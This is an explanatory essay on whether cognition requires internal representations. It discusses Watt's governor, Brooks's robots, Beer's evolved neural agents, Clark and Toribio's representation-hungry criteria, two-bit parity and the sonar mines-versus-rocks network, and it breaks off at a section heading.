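# Whether cognition needs internal representations: representation-hungry problems and embodied counterexamples

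## What an internal representation is, and how a steam governor works without one

An internal representation is a state inside an agent that stands in for something else and guides the agent's behaviour in its place. Someone walking home through thick fog still turns at the right corners, and the usual explanation is that something in the walker's head guides the turns as the sight of the corners would on a clear day. Cognitive science developed in the mid-twentieth century around explanations of this kind. In its standard account, thinking consists of operations on stored representations, much as a program operates on stored symbols. Two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proposed that a system of physical symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

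Whether an agent needs inner states that stand for the world in order to behave intelligently is an old question. From the mid-1980s, a number of roboticists and philosophers began to doubt that it does. They built or described machines that behaved sensibly although nothing inside them looked like a map, a plan or a description of the world. Some concluded that science can explain cognition without internal representations, a view called anti-representationalism. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that such machines prove little, because the problems they solve are not "representation-hungry".

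### Haugeland's three conditions

The answer depends heavily on what "standing for" requires. Clark and Toribio took their definition from the philosopher John Haugeland, who had set it out in 1991. On Haugeland's account an agent uses a representation when it meets three conditions:

1. The agent has to fit its behaviour to some feature of the world that is not reliably present to it.
2. It copes because something else stands in for that feature and guides behaviour instead.
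3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, one that can yield many related stand-ins for many related states of affairs.

Haugeland's own examples show what the conditions exclude. Some plants turn their leaves to follow the sun. The sun is present the whole time and its light can steer the leaves directly, so the plant needs nothing to stand in for it. Gastric juices are a harder case because they can start to flow before a meal arrives, and so in a sense they prepare the body for food that is not there yet. But they are not part of a general scheme of representation, as the marks on a street map are. With the same conventions that put a church on the map, a mapmaker could add a new school or move the church. There is no comparable system in which different arrangements of gastric juices would stand for different future meals.

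The definition also separates internal representation from internal state. Nearly every physical system has internal state, meaning that what it does next depends on its present condition as well as on what is acting on it. Randall Beer, a computer scientist whose simulated animals supply several of the later cases, gives the example of a fractionation column, the tower in which a refinery separates crude oil by boiling point. The temperature and mixture at each height depend on what has flowed in, and they affect what flows out. The column therefore has complex internal state that mediates between input and output, but engineers don't think the temperature halfway up stands for anything.

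An agent cannot have internal representations without internal states, because something inside it has to stand in for something else. But showing that an agent has internal states, even ones that carry traces of its past, is not enough to show that it has internal representations.

### The governor

The best-known argument against the view that cognition needs internal representations comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" Its central example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. Factory machinery needs a flywheel that turns at a constant speed, but the steam pressure and the load on the engine keep changing, so someone or something has to keep adjusting the steam valve.

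Van Gelder first imagines how a programmer would regulate a steam engine's speed. The programmer's device would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and the valve adjustment needed to produce it, adjust the valve, and start again. Such a device would store figures for the speed and pressure and work by operating on them.

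Watt's governor, which borrows an arrangement from windmills, does none of this. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and the faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing outwards and up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and open the valve, so more steam gets through.

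The motion of the arms obeys an equation that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The other constants are the acceleration due to gravity, g, the length of the arms, l, and the friction at the hinges, r. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the arm angle. On the right, the term in nω is the outward push from the spindle's rotation, the term in g is the pull of gravity back towards the vertical, and the last term is friction, which opposes the arms' motion.

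Suppose the engine speed stays fixed for a while. The arms come to rest where both their velocity and their acceleration are zero, which means that the outward throw exactly balances gravity. Setting the two terms equal and dividing by sin θ gives

cos θ = g / (l (nω)²)

If the arms are 0.3 metres long and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, they settle at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, and at about 59 degrees when it turns at 8. Below roughly 5.7 radians per second, the right-hand side of the equation exceeds 1, so no angle satisfies it and the arms hang down.

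Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time, provides terms for this behaviour that the later cases also use. At a fixed engine speed, the angle of the arms and the rate at which it is changing completely describe their condition. The set of all possible pairs of these numbers is the arms' state space, and any movement traces a path through it. With the spindle at 7 radians per second, paths from nearby starting points all end at the same state, with the arms steady at 48 degrees. An attractor is a state like this one, which a system settles into from nearby states. (An attractor can also be a cycle that the system repeats, as in a steady walking rhythm.) When the spindle speeds up to 8 radians per second, the attractor shifts to 59 degrees and the arms move towards it.

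In a working engine, the speed does not stay fixed, because the arms change it through the valve. Their movement therefore keeps shifting the attractor they are moving toward. Two systems that continuously shape each other's changes like this are coupled, and van Gelder thinks coupling is the lesson cognitive scientists should take from the governor.

### Does the arm angle stand for the engine's speed?

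Van Gelder thinks it is misleading to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed and that the governor works because of this. The philosopher William Bechtel defends that description in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He argues that a representational account has three components: the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user, which is a further process that acts on the state because of that information. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the steam valve.

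Van Gelder first argues that we should call a state a representation only if doing so helps us understand the system, and that standard accounts of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks the absence of the word shows very little, because those accounts still explain the governor by its arms, which rise when the engine speeds up and so close the valve. A flywheel's speed cannot work a valve by itself, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that a mechanical linkage could use. Anyone trying to understand the governor would need to know this first.

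Van Gelder and Bechtel agree that a correlation between arm angle and speed would not by itself make one a representation of the other, which is why Bechtel insists on a user. But van Gelder also denies that angle and speed are properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium, and the valve responds to them even while they lag. With the figures above, if the spindle jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second, the arms begin to accelerate upwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared, but at that instant they still hang at 48 degrees and the valve is still in the position for the old speed.

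Bechtel answers that a representation may be late, or plainly wrong, and still be a representation. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state represents something because of its function, not because of how often it has been accurate. If a plant never leaked radiation, an instrument built to detect leaks there might give only false alarms, but those alarms would still represent leaks.

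This reply seems right as far as it goes. There is also a mathematical point that softens the lag. Rearranging the equation of motion gives

(nω)² = [d²θ/dt² + r (dθ/dt) + (g/l) sin θ] / (cos θ sin θ)

so, whenever the arms are off the vertical, their angle, velocity and acceleration together fix the engine's speed exactly, with no lag at all. It would be a mistake to lean on this too hard, though. The linkage passes on only the angle, and on Bechtel's own account what matters is the information that the user can act on. The valve gets the slightly stale version.

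The argument van Gelder considers deepest is that representation is "the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for describing how arm angle and engine speed are related. Each determines the other at every moment, and he thinks this relation is too complex to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel argues that a state can stand in for something even while it is coupled to that thing and helps to change it.

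Whether the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed depends on whether the thing represented must sometimes be absent, a condition that neither van Gelder nor Bechtel dwells on. Van Gelder defines a representation as a state that stands in for some further state of affairs by virtue of a general scheme, and so lets the system behave appropriately. This definition, which Bechtel quotes, keeps most of Haugeland's account but omits the absence requirement. On that wording, Bechtel has the stronger case, because the arm angle mediates systematically between speed and valve, with a different angle for each working speed. If the requirement is restored, the arm angle no longer qualifies, because the engine's speed is never absent from the governor. It drives the arms for as long as the engine runs, as the sun drives the leaves, and if someone disconnected the spindle, the arms would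 drop and the regulation would stop.

Bechtel could object that the speed is not present *to the valve*, which responds only to the arms. But plants have intermediate links too. Light from one side alters the distribution of growth hormone in a stem, and the hormone makes the shaded side grow faster. If every such link counts as a representation, so does the hormone, and the contrast Haugeland wanted to draw disappears. On Haugeland's stricter conditions, which Clark and Toribio use, the governor regulates the engine without an internal representation.

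Bechtel himself claims little more than this. He calls the arm angle a very low-level representation and the governor a not particularly interesting example of a representational system. He suggests that dynamicists such as van Gelder may really be rejecting only higher-level representations, such as concepts, sentences or diagrams in the head. Using dynamical mathematics does not in itself mean rejecting representations. Bechtel quotes a passage in which van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port grant that attractors, paths through state space and parameter settings can all serve as representations.

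### Robots and a walking insect

Mobile robots also provided support for anti-representationalism. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors and could run without the layers above it. In Allen, an early robot, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a further layer overrode the wandering to steer it towards distant places. No layer built a map of the room for the others to use. Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm controller monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning. The part of the robot that found a can and steered towards it sent the arm no signal that a can was ready. Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world get in the way and that a robot does better to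 sense the world directly. His robots did have some internal state, since their layers contained timers and simple switching circuits, but it is hard to identify anything in them that stood in for an absent can or wall.

In work published in 1992, Beer and John Gallagher simulated a six-legged insect with a small artificial nervous system. Each leg had five model neurons, three that moved it and two interneurons, plus a sensor for the leg's angle. The best controllers made the simulated insect walk as many fast-moving insects do, with the front and back legs on one side stepping together with the middle leg on the other. Beer and Gallagher developed some controllers with the leg sensors working and some without. Anti-representationalists liked the result for controllers that had always had sensors, which tended to depend on them. The stepping rhythm arose from the loop through neurons, leg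 and sensor, and the network contained no separate plan of the gait.

The controllers that could walk without sensors are a harder case for them. In those controllers, the network's own rhythm replaced signals from the legs, so a defender of representations could fairly say that it stood in for those signals. But it is doubtful that one repeating rhythm amounts to a general scheme, as Haugeland requires.

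### Networks that evolve

The insect's nervous system was a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN: a small network whose units change smoothly in time and feed back on one another. Beer and others have used such networks ever since for simulated agents, and each unit follows the same equation:

τᵢ (dyᵢ/dt) = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

The quantity yᵢ is the state of unit i, loosely comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell. A larger time constant τᵢ makes the state change more slowly. The term −yᵢ makes the state decay towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum adds the influence of every unit j in the network, which can include unit i itself. The output of unit j is σ(yⱼ + bⱼ), where the bias bⱼ sets how easily the unit becomes active and the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the output between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ multiplies that output and may be positive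 or negative, so one unit can excite or suppress another. The term Iᵢ is the input from the agent's sensors.

Even one such unit can stay changed by a past input. A unit with a self-connection of weight 8, a bias of −4 and no input has two attractors, at about 0.17 and 7.83, with a tipping point at 4 between them. If it starts at the lower attractor and receives an input of 2 for five time constants, its state climbs past 4. When the input ends, the state settles at 7.83 and stays there. Because it now depends on an input that has ended, it is an internal state in Beer's sense, like the temperatures in the refinery column. To call it an internal representation, one would have to look at the rest of the agent and find that the lingering activity guides behaviour in place of the missing input.

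Beer and Gallagher set the weights in the walking insect with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with a population of random settings for the weights, biases and time constants. It runs an agent with each setting and scores the result, in this case by how far forward the insect walks in a fixed time. It then fills the next generation with more copies of the higher-scoring settings, making random changes and swapping parts between them. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

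The experimenter still chooses the body, the sensors, the size of the network and the scoring, and those choices can make a task easier or harder to solve in a particular way. But the experimenter doesn't specify how the network should do the task. Whether anything inside an evolved agent stands in for the world is therefore an open question, as it wouldn't be for a robot that a programmer had built with a map. Because the network is so small, a researcher can investigate by following every unit through a whole trial.

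## The two criteria for a representation-hungry problem

Researchers can follow every unit in a small evolved network, but what they find matters to the dispute only if the agent's task might have required an internal representation in the first place. In their 1994 paper, Clark and Toribio proposed a way to pick out such tasks. They call a problem representation-hungry if it meets one or both of these criteria:

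1. The absence criterion: solving the problem takes "reasoning" about things that are absent, things that don't exist, or situations that are contrary to fact.
2. The unruly-inputs criterion: the agent must be "selectively sensitive to parameters whose ambient physical manifestations are complex and unruly".

Later writers often call the two kinds of case "the absent" and "the abstract". The word "abstract" doesn't fit the second kind well, as the example of numbers will show.

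### Things that send no signal

Clark and Toribio use "reasoning" broadly. Degenaar and Myin note in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014) that the term covers even keeping track of something or preparing for something that has not happened yet.

Clark and Toribio's main example comes from macaques. When macaques fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support those who groom her. Macaques therefore benefit from avoiding contests with rivals they have seen grooming such a female, and they often do avoid them, even long after the grooming has ended. By then a macaque can see neither the grooming nor the fight in which the female might support the rival, and if the macaque backs off, that fight will never happen. Clark and Toribio think that, at first sight, a good explanation has to credit the macaque with some representation of the social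 ranks and some stored knowledge of who groomed whom.

In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026), Marco Facchin counts a thing as absent if it sends the agent no signal that the agent could use to guide its behaviour. Numbers, which most philosophers would give as their first example of abstract objects, count as absent by this definition. Someone who solves x² = 9 is dealing with 3 and −3, and neither reflects light or makes a sound.

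The same reading covers some practical behaviour. A shopper choosing beans for tomorrow's coffee can use the shelves and labels as a guide at every step, but the coffee does not exist yet. Schlosser, however, argues in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* that planning over time is representation-hungry in its own right and doesn't reduce to thought about absent or abstract things.

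### All and only the Pope's belongings

Picking out all and only the things that belong to the Pope is a problem that meets the unruly-inputs criterion. His ring, robes and staff are in plain view, but they look nothing like each other, and no visible feature marks all of them as his. Clark and Toribio call such a case "open-endedly disjunctive", meaning that the physical signs of the property form a list of alternatives (a ring like this, or a robe like that, or ...) that nobody could complete, because the Pope might always acquire something new.

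To find *all* the Pope's belongings, an agent has to treat a ring and a robe alike, although they affect its senses very differently. Giving one response to many unlike inputs is called compression. To find *only* his belongings, the agent has to treat the Pope's ring differently from a perfect copy in a souvenir shop. This is dilation, in which identical or nearly identical inputs lead to different responses. Because a perfect copy looks exactly the same, the agent also needs to know where each ring came from, which is another case of absence.

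Clark and Toribio propose that the agent first maps the varied inputs to one inner state and then bases its further processing on it. For example, once the agent has marked the ring and the robe as the Pope's, it can apply a single rule to both, such as "don't touch".

The unruly-inputs criterion fits a little awkwardly with Haugeland's first condition, that the feature is not reliably present, because the ring is present. Clark and Toribio need to say that the relevant feature is the ownership, not the ring, and that ownership produces no signal of its own. That seems a fair extension of Haugeland's idea, but it makes the criterion depend on how one describes the feature the agent responds to.

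### Two-bit parity

Parity is a small problem that requires both compression and dilation. The input is two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | Correct answer | At least one bit is 1 | Both bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither bit alone helps predict the answer. Whether a bit is 0 or 1, the answer could still be either, depending on the other bit. Similarity between inputs is also misleading, because inputs that differ in one bit need opposite answers, while inputs that differ in both bits (01 and 10, or 00 and 11) need the same answer.

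A unit that compares a weighted sum of the two bits with a threshold cannot solve the problem. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂, and the unit outputs 1 when the sum exceeds t and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 for the input 00, where the sum is zero, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 for 10 and 01, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 for 11.

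The last two columns of the table show how recoding the input makes the problem easy. One intermediate threshold unit responds when at least one bit is 1, and another responds when both are. Subtracting the "both" column from the "at least one" column gives the correct answer in every row. The new code makes 01 and 10 identical, which is compression, and the final subtraction separates them from their neighbours 00 and 11, which is dilation.

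Clark developed this idea with the computer scientist Chris Thornton. They distinguished two classes of learning problem, first in a report from June 1993 and then in a much-discussed journal article, *Trading spaces* (Clark and Thornton, 1997). In a type-1 problem, the pattern to learn shows up in the statistics of the data as they stand. In a type-2 problem, it shows up only after the data are systematically recoded, and a learner cannot try every recoding because the number of possible recodings is unlimited.

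Parity shows how badly a learner can do if it relies only on surface statistics. Suppose it has seen every two-bit input except 11. Whenever either bit was 1, the answer was 1, so the learner would predict 1 for 11, but the correct answer is 0. By symmetry, the same happens whichever of the four inputs one leaves out.

*What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?* (1997), a commentary published alongside the article, argued that the distinction is ill-defined, since trivial functions such as identity (where the output repeats the input) fit neither class and the two classes seem to have the same scope. Even with better definitions, part of this worry would remain, because whether a problem needs recoding depends on the form in which the agent receives the data. For example, parity would be trivial for an agent with a sensor that responded to the *difference* between two signals. A problem is therefore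 unruly only relative to an agent's senses, and a designer can make an agent's task more or less representation-hungry by choosing different sensors.

### The argument and its conclusion

With the criteria in place, Clark and Toribio's reply to the anti-representationalists goes roughly like this:

1. The governor, Brooks's robots and the walking insect do their jobs without internal representations.
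2. In all of these cases, the surroundings supply a signal that can drive the behaviour directly.
3. In a representation-hungry problem there is no such signal, because the thing that matters is absent or because its signs are too varied to use as they come.
4. Animals and people solve such problems anyway, so they must get the information from somewhere.
5. The obvious place to look is inside the agent, for something that stands in for the missing signal.

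The first three steps of the argument imply that nobody can generalise from the governor and the robots to cognition as a whole, because they are a biased sample. This would hold even if no animal had ever had an internal representation. The last two steps make a stronger claim, that there is reason to expect internal representations in the harder cases, and critics mostly attack this claim.

Clark and Toribio hold even the positive conclusion tentatively. They call the need for representations "prima facie", and they deny that a representation-free explanation of object recognition or counterfactual reasoning is "simply inconceivable". They object that nobody had yet produced one. Facchin therefore reads the argument as an empirical challenge and not as an attempt to prove that some kinds of thought *must* involve representations. He seems right. Many of Clark and Toribio's critics, and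 a fair number of their supporters, have taken them to claim a necessity they explicitly disclaimed.

Clark and Toribio also doubt that every system either has internal representations or lacks them, and they propose a continuum instead. One end is direct coupling, where the surroundings drive behaviour with little internal processing, as the sun drives the movement of a plant's leaves. Systems further along have to recode their inputs, and the more compression and dilation this takes, the stronger the case for calling their inner states representations. Systems at the far end have a full scheme of stand-ins that they can call up and combine when the things they stand for are absent.

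The continuum helps explain Bechtel's view that the governor's arm angle is a very low-level representation, since he and van Gelder could be disagreeing about where on the scale the word "representation" starts to apply. But it also weakens the challenge somewhat, because an anti-representationalist can agree that an agent recodes its inputs and dispute only whether that much recoding counts as representation. For the disagreement to be about more than a word, one has to say what the inner state does in the particular case.

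### Did the description of the task settle the answer?

William Ramsey, a philosopher critical of loose talk of representation, suspected that Clark and Toribio had assumed their conclusion. On Facchin's account of Ramsey's 2007 book, the objection is that Clark and Toribio describe the representation-hungry tasks as thinking and reasoning about things, which are already representational terms and so guarantee that the tasks require representations. In *Must cognition be representational?* (2017), Ramsey argues more generally against defining cognition as a process that involves representations, partly because such a definition would stop the representational theory of mind from being an empirical claim.

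The charge is fair against anyone who argues from the word "reasoning". But one can describe the macaques without it. A macaque backs away from one rival but not from another that looks equally strong, depending on what it saw each of them do yesterday. This description mentions only behaviour and past events. The problem remains, because something that lasted from yesterday until today must make the macaque treat the two rivals differently. Facchin, who is sceptical of representations, also thinks that some representation-hungry tasks have no representational description built in.

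The plain description shows that something has kept a trace of the grooming, but it doesn't establish that the trace is a *representation*. The trace could be in the macaque or in its surroundings. Even if it is in the macaque, it might be only an internal state like that of a column in an oil refinery.

Farid Zahnoun thinks, in a related objection, that the argument confuses what needs explaining with what explains it, and that much of its appeal comes from an old and unscientific principle that like causes like. If a thought is about something absent, such as the cathedral in Milan, the principle leads one to expect that the machinery behind the thought has a part that is also about that absent thing. But explanations don't generally work like this, and no one expects hydrogen atoms to be wet just because water is.

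The temptation Zahnoun identifies is real, and one example is the step from "the macaque knows who groomed the female" to "there is an item in its head that means *this one groomed the female*". The causal version of the argument does not depend on that step. If behaviour today varies with an event yesterday, a physical difference must have carried the effect forward, whether or not that difference resembles a thought. Zahnoun's objection applies when someone adds that the physical difference has the same *content* as the thought.

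### Spark plugs, staircase lamps and bits of iron

Ramsey also attacked the unruly-inputs criterion, using a car's spark plug as a counterexample. How fast the plug fires depends on the position of the pedals and on the cruise control. A foot on the accelerator and an electronic speed setting are physically very different, yet they can have the same effect on the plug. So the plug responds to a disjunctive set of causes, but nobody wants to say that it represents them. *Representation Re-construed* discusses two more of Ramsey's examples, which he uses against the wider idea that a state represents whatever reliably produces it. On that idea, a gun's firing pin would represent the position of the trigger, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

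Degenaar and Myin make a similar point with the example of a small piece of iron. One can move it by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet nearby. These different causes converge on one effect, but the iron's movement does not represent any of them. If convergence in a brain is supposed to be different, a further theory of representation has to explain why, and that theory, rather than the unruliness of the inputs, would justify talk of representations.

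Both examples involve compression without dilation. The iron moves when anything pushes it hard enough, and it cannot respond to the right pushes while ignoring others that are nearly the same. By contrast, the Pope's belongings are hard to pick out because the agent must also leave the cardinals' rings alone. But the criterion still fails if it also requires dilation. Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the bottom and another at the top, wired so that the lamp lights when exactly one switch is up. This is two-bit parity, the same problem that needs recoding, and two switches and some wire solve it, though no one would say that the wires represent the switches.

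Such examples count against the view that compression and dilation are enough to make an inner state a representation. They fall short of Clark and Toribio's own examples because an electrician can list every input in advance, four in the case of the staircase, and build in a response to each. Nobody could wire up a device for the Pope's belongings this way, because the list has no end. A device that coped with new items would have to use something that connects them, such as a record of purchases and gifts. Any reason to expect internal representations here comes from this open-endedness, which Clark and Toribio mention in a parenthesis as only one example of unruliness. Open-endedness also makes Haugeland's general scheme useful, since a scheme can produce stand-ins for new cases.

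Degenaar and Myin have a second argument, which is harder to answer. On Clark and Toribio's account, a system solves an unruly problem by bringing the inputs under one inner state, which the rest of the system then uses. That inner state sets off the right response, just as a simple stimulus does in an easy problem. If an agent can respond to a simple stimulus without representing it, its later stages should be able to respond to an equally simple inner state without representing anything. The best reply is probably that a simple stimulus, such as sunlight on a leaf, is what the agent must respond to, whereas the inner state only stands in for it and can be wrong about it. But that reply relies on Haugeland's account of standing in, and the unruliness of the inputs gives it no extra support.

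### The missing sideboard

Degenaar and Myin treat the absence criterion similarly. They think the absence of a thing does not by itself add to any reasons one may already have for positing representations in ordinary perception.

In the first example, a woman has for years walked around a sideboard to get through her hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but she still walks the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off and she hasn't noticed. Her behavior now fits an absent object. But removing the sideboard changed nothing in her, so if she avoided it without representing it last week, she isn't representing it today.

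This is correct, but it doesn't apply to the macaques. The walker's curve no longer serves any purpose, and she would walk it whether or not anyone had moved the sideboard. Her case would be closer to theirs if someone moved the sideboard every evening and switched off the light, so that each morning she had to choose her route by where she last saw it. Her route would then vary with something she couldn't see, and an old habit would not explain how.

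Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that the sideboard is a contrived case and turn to mental imagery, where the object is normally absent. Many researchers think that imagining something is continuous with seeing it. The two involve many of the same brain areas, and people who picture an object tend to make the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it. Random eye movements disrupt the imagery. Imagery can therefore be described as a partial re-enactment of seeing. Someone who thinks that seeing consists in building an inner picture will say that imagery reuses that picture. Other accounts of seeing do without an inner picture. On these accounts, seeing a red patch is exploring it with the eyes and head and encountering the particular changes in stimulation that a red patch produces. Imagery would then be a reduced, mostly hidden version of the same exploration. So whether imagery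 involves representations depends on whether perception does, and the absence of the object makes no difference.

This answers the claim that absence *proves* representation, but it leaves a gap. When someone explores a real red patch, the patch supplies the changes that follow each movement. When they imagine it, the patch supplies nothing, yet their eyes still follow a path that suits this object rather than another. Something has to select that path. Degenaar and Myin can say it is a skill the person learned by looking at real objects, and they may be right. But the skill then fills part of the patch's role, which looks much like standing in for it. Clark and Toribio asked for an explanation of how that role is filled, and the re-enactment account suggests where to look for one but does not yet provide it.

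### Can the macaques see what they need?

If the challenge is empirical, the way to meet it is to explain a representation-hungry case. Facchin tries something like this with the macaques, as part of a larger argument that an agent's surroundings usually supply the information it needs.

He points out that the facts about rank and alliance may be less hidden than Clark and Toribio assumed. Closely allied monkeys spend much of their time near each other, because grooming requires it and they tolerate each other best. They also forage in the same groups and sleep in the same places. Dominant and submissive monkeys give conspicuous, consistent signals, which are sometimes clear enough for untrained people to work out the social order. A macaque that regularly sees a rival next to a dominant female could come to associate the two. It would then treat the rival with caution, without needing to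 represent every monkey's rank internally.

Facchin adds that those who believe in the chart bear the burden of proof. Psychologists who study animals follow Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behavior. In practice, they first try to explain the behavior by learned association and posit representations only when that fails.

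This is persuasive as a warning against assuming too much about macaques, but less so as a way of explaining their behaviour without appealing to anything inside them. The behaviour that impressed Clark and Toribio continues after the grooming is over. If the macaque meets the rival alone, it can't see the female, and it backs off because of an association it learned earlier and still carries. Facchin counts learned associations as non-representational, in line with how psychologists usually draw the contrast. A defender of representations could answer that this association guides the macaque in place of the missing female, which would satisfy two of Haugeland's conditions and leave open only whether the association belongs to a general scheme.

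An experiment could help to decide whether the macaque has something like an inner chart of ranks and alliances or has only learned to be wary of a particular rival. Suppose it sees the high-ranking female lose her position and then meets one of her groomers alone. In the first case, it should stop avoiding the groomer at once, because her support no longer helps him. In the second, it should keep avoiding him until it has a new experience with him that changes its response. Clark and Toribio's description of the macaques is consistent with either outcome.

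Both sides have a burden of proof. Someone who says that this macaque has a chart in its head must argue for it. But Clark and Toribio's opponents claimed that *no* cognition requires internal representations, and a universal claim needs support from more than easy cases. Facchin concedes that those who deny all representations take on a substantial burden. He says his paper tries only to show that the challenge to this denial does not arise, and does not defend the denial itself.

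### Rocks, mines and hidden units

For the unruly-inputs criterion, Facchin's most detailed example is an artificial neural network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. Its task was to tell from a sonar echo whether the sound had bounced off a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, or a rock of about the same shape. Facchin classes the task as representation-hungry because no single feature of the echo distinguishes the two. Yet he notes that a network with no hidden units, whose inputs connect directly to its outputs, can do it "with a high degree of accuracy". Philosophers who look for representations in networks usually look in the activity of hidden units, so Facchin concludes that a network without them has no internal representations and that the echo alone must carry enough information for the task.

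He also argues that the connections themselves are not representations. They stay fixed while the network runs, so they do not track anything. Each connection also helps process every echo, so none corresponds to any one thing in the world.

The published accuracies make the example look weaker. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany the public version of the data, describes 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, recorded at many different angles. Each echo consists of 60 numbers giving the energy in successive frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks with between 0 and 24 hidden units on some of the echoes and tested them on the rest. They split the echoes at random in one series of experiments, and in the other they tried to give both the training and test sets a fair share of every angle. The table gives the percentage of test echoes that each network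 classified correctly.

| Hidden units | Random split | Split balanced by angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

The network without hidden units scored 73 to 77 per cent, which is not a high degree of accuracy but is better than the 53 per cent that always answering "cylinder" would score on the full set. On the balanced split it misclassified about 27 echoes in every 100, against fewer than 10 for the network with 12 hidden units. Two hidden units were enough to cut its errors nearly in half. The advantage was smaller on the random split, and scores there varied too much between test sets to give it much weight (the standard deviation was about 8 points for the network without hidden units). A simple method that gives each new echo the label of the most similar stored one scored 82.7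 per cent. Three trained human listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard details in the raw sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

In Facchin's defence, the training procedure did not find the best weights for the simple network. Later analysis showed that a single weighted sum with a threshold can separate all 208 echoes without error. Having 60 numbers for each echo does not by itself explain this, because if the echoes were labelled by coin toss, the chance that any such sum would separate them would be less than one in a million. The echoes therefore contain a real pattern that a network without hidden units could in principle use, although Gorman and Sejnowski's network did not learn it.

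But this defence makes the task a worse example of representation hunger. If a weighted sum can sort these echoes, the difference between rock and metal is already present in the data, and the problem is type 1 in Clark and Thornton's terms. By contrast, no weighted sum can solve parity. Facchin needs a task whose signals are too unruly to use directly and a network that succeeds by using them directly, but the better the network does, the less reason there is to think the signals are unruly.

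The accuracies also have no bearing on where the information comes from. The network with 12 hidden units receives the same 60 numbers as the network with none. Its advantage is that it can recode them, just as the two intermediate units in the parity example recoded the two bits, which together already contained the answer. Unruly inputs can contain all the relevant information and still need processing before an agent can act on it. Whether the hidden units that recode the inputs also *stand in* for anything is a separate question. Answering it would require looking at what each unit responds to and how the rest of the network uses it.

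## A simulated agent that tells circles from diamonds by moving

In a 1996 paper, Randall Beer evolved small simulated agents that catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. In 2003 he published a detailed analysis of one of them, "The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent". He calls such behaviour minimally cognitive. It is simple enough to analyse closely, but cognitive scientists usually explain behaviour of this kind with internal representations. A symbolic program for the same job would contain a "diamond" symbol, as *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) points out, and would need a way to map each diamond it met onto that symbol.

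### The task and the network

The agent has a round body 30 units across and moves left or right along the floor of an arena 400 units wide and 275 high. Circles with a diameter of 30 and diamonds with sides of 30 fall straight down, one at a time. They fall at a speed of 3 and the agent can move at up to 5, so it has time to inspect each object before it lands.

Seven rays fan upwards from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. When a ray meets an object, it gives an input that rises linearly from 0 at a distance of 220 units to 10 at zero distance. The input is also 0 if the ray meets nothing.

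The controller is a CTRNN with 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. In the notation used for the walking insect, the agent's horizontal velocity is

dx/dt = 5 [σ(y₁₃ + b₁₃) − σ(y₁₄ + b₁₄)]

where y₁₃ and y₁₄ are the states of the two motor neurons. The wiring is symmetrical, so an object on the left produces the mirror image of the response to an object on the right.

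A genetic algorithm tuned the network. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands closely replicated the experiment and describe the scoring in *Active Shape Discrimination with Physical Reservoir Computers*. They take the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of the fall, cap it at 45 and divide by 45 to get a number d between 0 and 1. A circle earns 1 − d and a diamond earns d. The final score is the average over objects dropped from evenly spaced points up to 50 units to either side. The cap stops an agent from making up for missed circles by moving very far from diamonds.

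This score can fall below 100 per cent even when the agent gets every object right. An agent that stops 9 units off-centre under a circle has caught it but earns only 0.8. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used lines in place of diamonds and evolved a similar agent that caught every circle and avoided every line, yet scored 97.8 per cent.

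### How scanning sorts the objects

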